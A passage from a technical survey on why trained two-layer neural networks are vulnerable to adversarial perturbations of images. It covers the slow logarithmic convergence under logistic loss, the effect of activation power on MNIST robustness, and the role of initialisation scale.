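With the logistic loss, outputs grow without limit while the leftover weights stay fixed, so an attacker needs ever larger changes in the unused directions, and the weakness disappears in the limit. Theorems about infinite training do not capture this weakness, because the weights of a KKT point are combinations of training inputs and have no leftover part. But the outputs grow only about as fast as log t. Raising them from 10 to 20 takes roughly e^10, or 22,000, times as many steps, so networks trained in practice keep the weakness.

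The two-neuron network of Smorodinsky and colleagues, with training points −1 and 1, approaches its limit at the rate 1/log t even though it has no unused directions. Training can at first make this network less robust. With the biases at zero and weights of the correct signs, the boundary starts at 0, the best position. If one weight is much larger than the other in absolute value, the neuron with the smaller weight has the larger loss on its example, so its bias grows faster and the boundary moves away from 0.

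For instance, let the starting weights be 2.85 and −0.25 and the step size 0.3. By the update rules, the boundary moves to about 0.21 within 100 steps. After a million steps it is still at 0.09, and after a billion at 0.06. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove a lower bound for starts of this kind, which applies at every step t after the first 7/η:

distance of the boundary from 0 ≥ 1 / (25 + 5 log(1 + 4ηt)).

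At a million steps the bound is about 0.01, well below the calculated value. A standard random initialisation produces such a start with fixed positive probability, so the slow phase is not rare. Smorodinsky and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations from random weights with zero biases, and 2,368 reached low loss. In about a tenth of those runs, the difference between the two biases approached a value of at least 1, which makes the boundary especially slow to return.

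The 1/log t rate is, as the paper says, prohibitively slow for anyone who needs the optimal boundary, but the loss of robustness in the example is modest. At worst, the nearest training point is still 0.79 from the boundary, compared with 1 at the optimum. This shortfall is much smaller than that of a feature-averaging network with many clusters.

Such delays limit how well theorems about infinite training apply to real networks, whether the theorems prove fragility or robustness. The finite-time results by Li and colleagues and by Melamed and colleagues are more relevant to actual training in this respect.

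Smorodinsky and colleagues point out that Min and Vidal's positive theorem concerns gradient flow and so does not account for the number of steps. But the logarithmic delay need not affect it, because the squared loss has a finite target, so the weights do not have to grow forever. In Min and Vidal's simulations with 5,000 examples in ten clusters, gradient descent came close to the robust network within 600 steps.

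Other optimisers might shorten the delay under the exponential loss. For linear classifiers, gradient descent with steps that grow as the loss falls approaches the largest margin at the rate 1/t instead of 1/log t. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that such large steps could permanently switch off neurons in a ReLU network, and that faster methods may favour different solutions.

### Tests on real data and deeper networks

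The evidence from real data is strongest for the activation function's effect on robustness. Min and Vidal trained two-layer networks to recognise MNIST digits, using Adam and ordinary starting weights. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent over five runs.

| Attack | p = 1 (ReLU) | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.05 | 51.2 | 84.4 | 89.2 | 91.3 |
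| ℓ∞, radius 0.1 | 4.0 | 34.6 | 52.2 | 63.7 |
| ℓ2, radius 1 | 30.1 | 64.0 | 72.6 | 77.5 |
| ℓ2, radius 2 | 0.7 | 10.1 | 16.5 | 23.9 |
| ℓ1, radius 5 | 50.0 | 74.4 | 78.0 | 80.7 |
| ℓ1, radius 10 | 9.8 | 29.4 | 35.4 | 40.2 |

Raising the power p improved accuracy under every attack, with almost no loss of accuracy on unchanged images. The theory does not fully explain this gain. The largest improvement usually comes from raising p from 1 to 2, but at p = 2 the alignment mechanism favours neither single clusters nor their average. The suppression of weak matches already occurs at p = 2 and may explain more of the gain.

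Min and Vidal also trained networks to tell even digits from odd ones, a task with five natural clusters per class. Robustness to ℓ∞ attacks again rose with p, but the neurons did not align with individual digits. The hidden activations varied in more directions than those of the ReLU network, which Min and Vidal conjecture explains the gain. In a third test, they grouped the 256 classes of the Caltech256 dataset into ten, took image features from a 152-layer network trained on ImageNet, and trained only a two-layer network on those features. Higher values of p gave better accuracy with and without attacks.

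Melamed and colleagues tested the effect of starting weights in a three-layer network, using MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. They divided the first layer's starting weights by various factors, trained the network and attacked 200 images. Smaller starting weights increased how far an attack had to move an image, both when it was limited to the unused directions and when it could go in any direction. They had almost no effect on attacks within the 32 dimensions.

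The projected data fit the theorem's assumption exactly, but ordinary images do not. In the original MNIST data, 153 of the 784 dimensions hold 95% of the variance, as do 216 of the 3,072 in CIFAR-10. The remaining dimensions still contain a little variance, so training can slowly change the weights there. Melamed and colleagues illustrated the effect of weight decay only on artificial datasets of seven and 25 points, where it moved the decision boundary away from the data much as smaller starting weights did.

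Evidence on the other two factors is less direct. The limit of 0.71 applies to ideal clusters, and the closest test on real images is Li and colleagues' experiment with merged CIFAR-10 classes. The 1/log t rate is supported by a proof and simulations with two training points. Lyu and Li tested longer training on real images, but did not measure how far the networks remained from the best possible boundary.

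The theorems by Min and Vidal, Melamed and colleagues, and Smorodinsky and colleagues all concern two-layer networks. In Min and Vidal's test with 20 clusters, a four-layer ReLU network and a network with the smooth tanh activation also failed to become robust.
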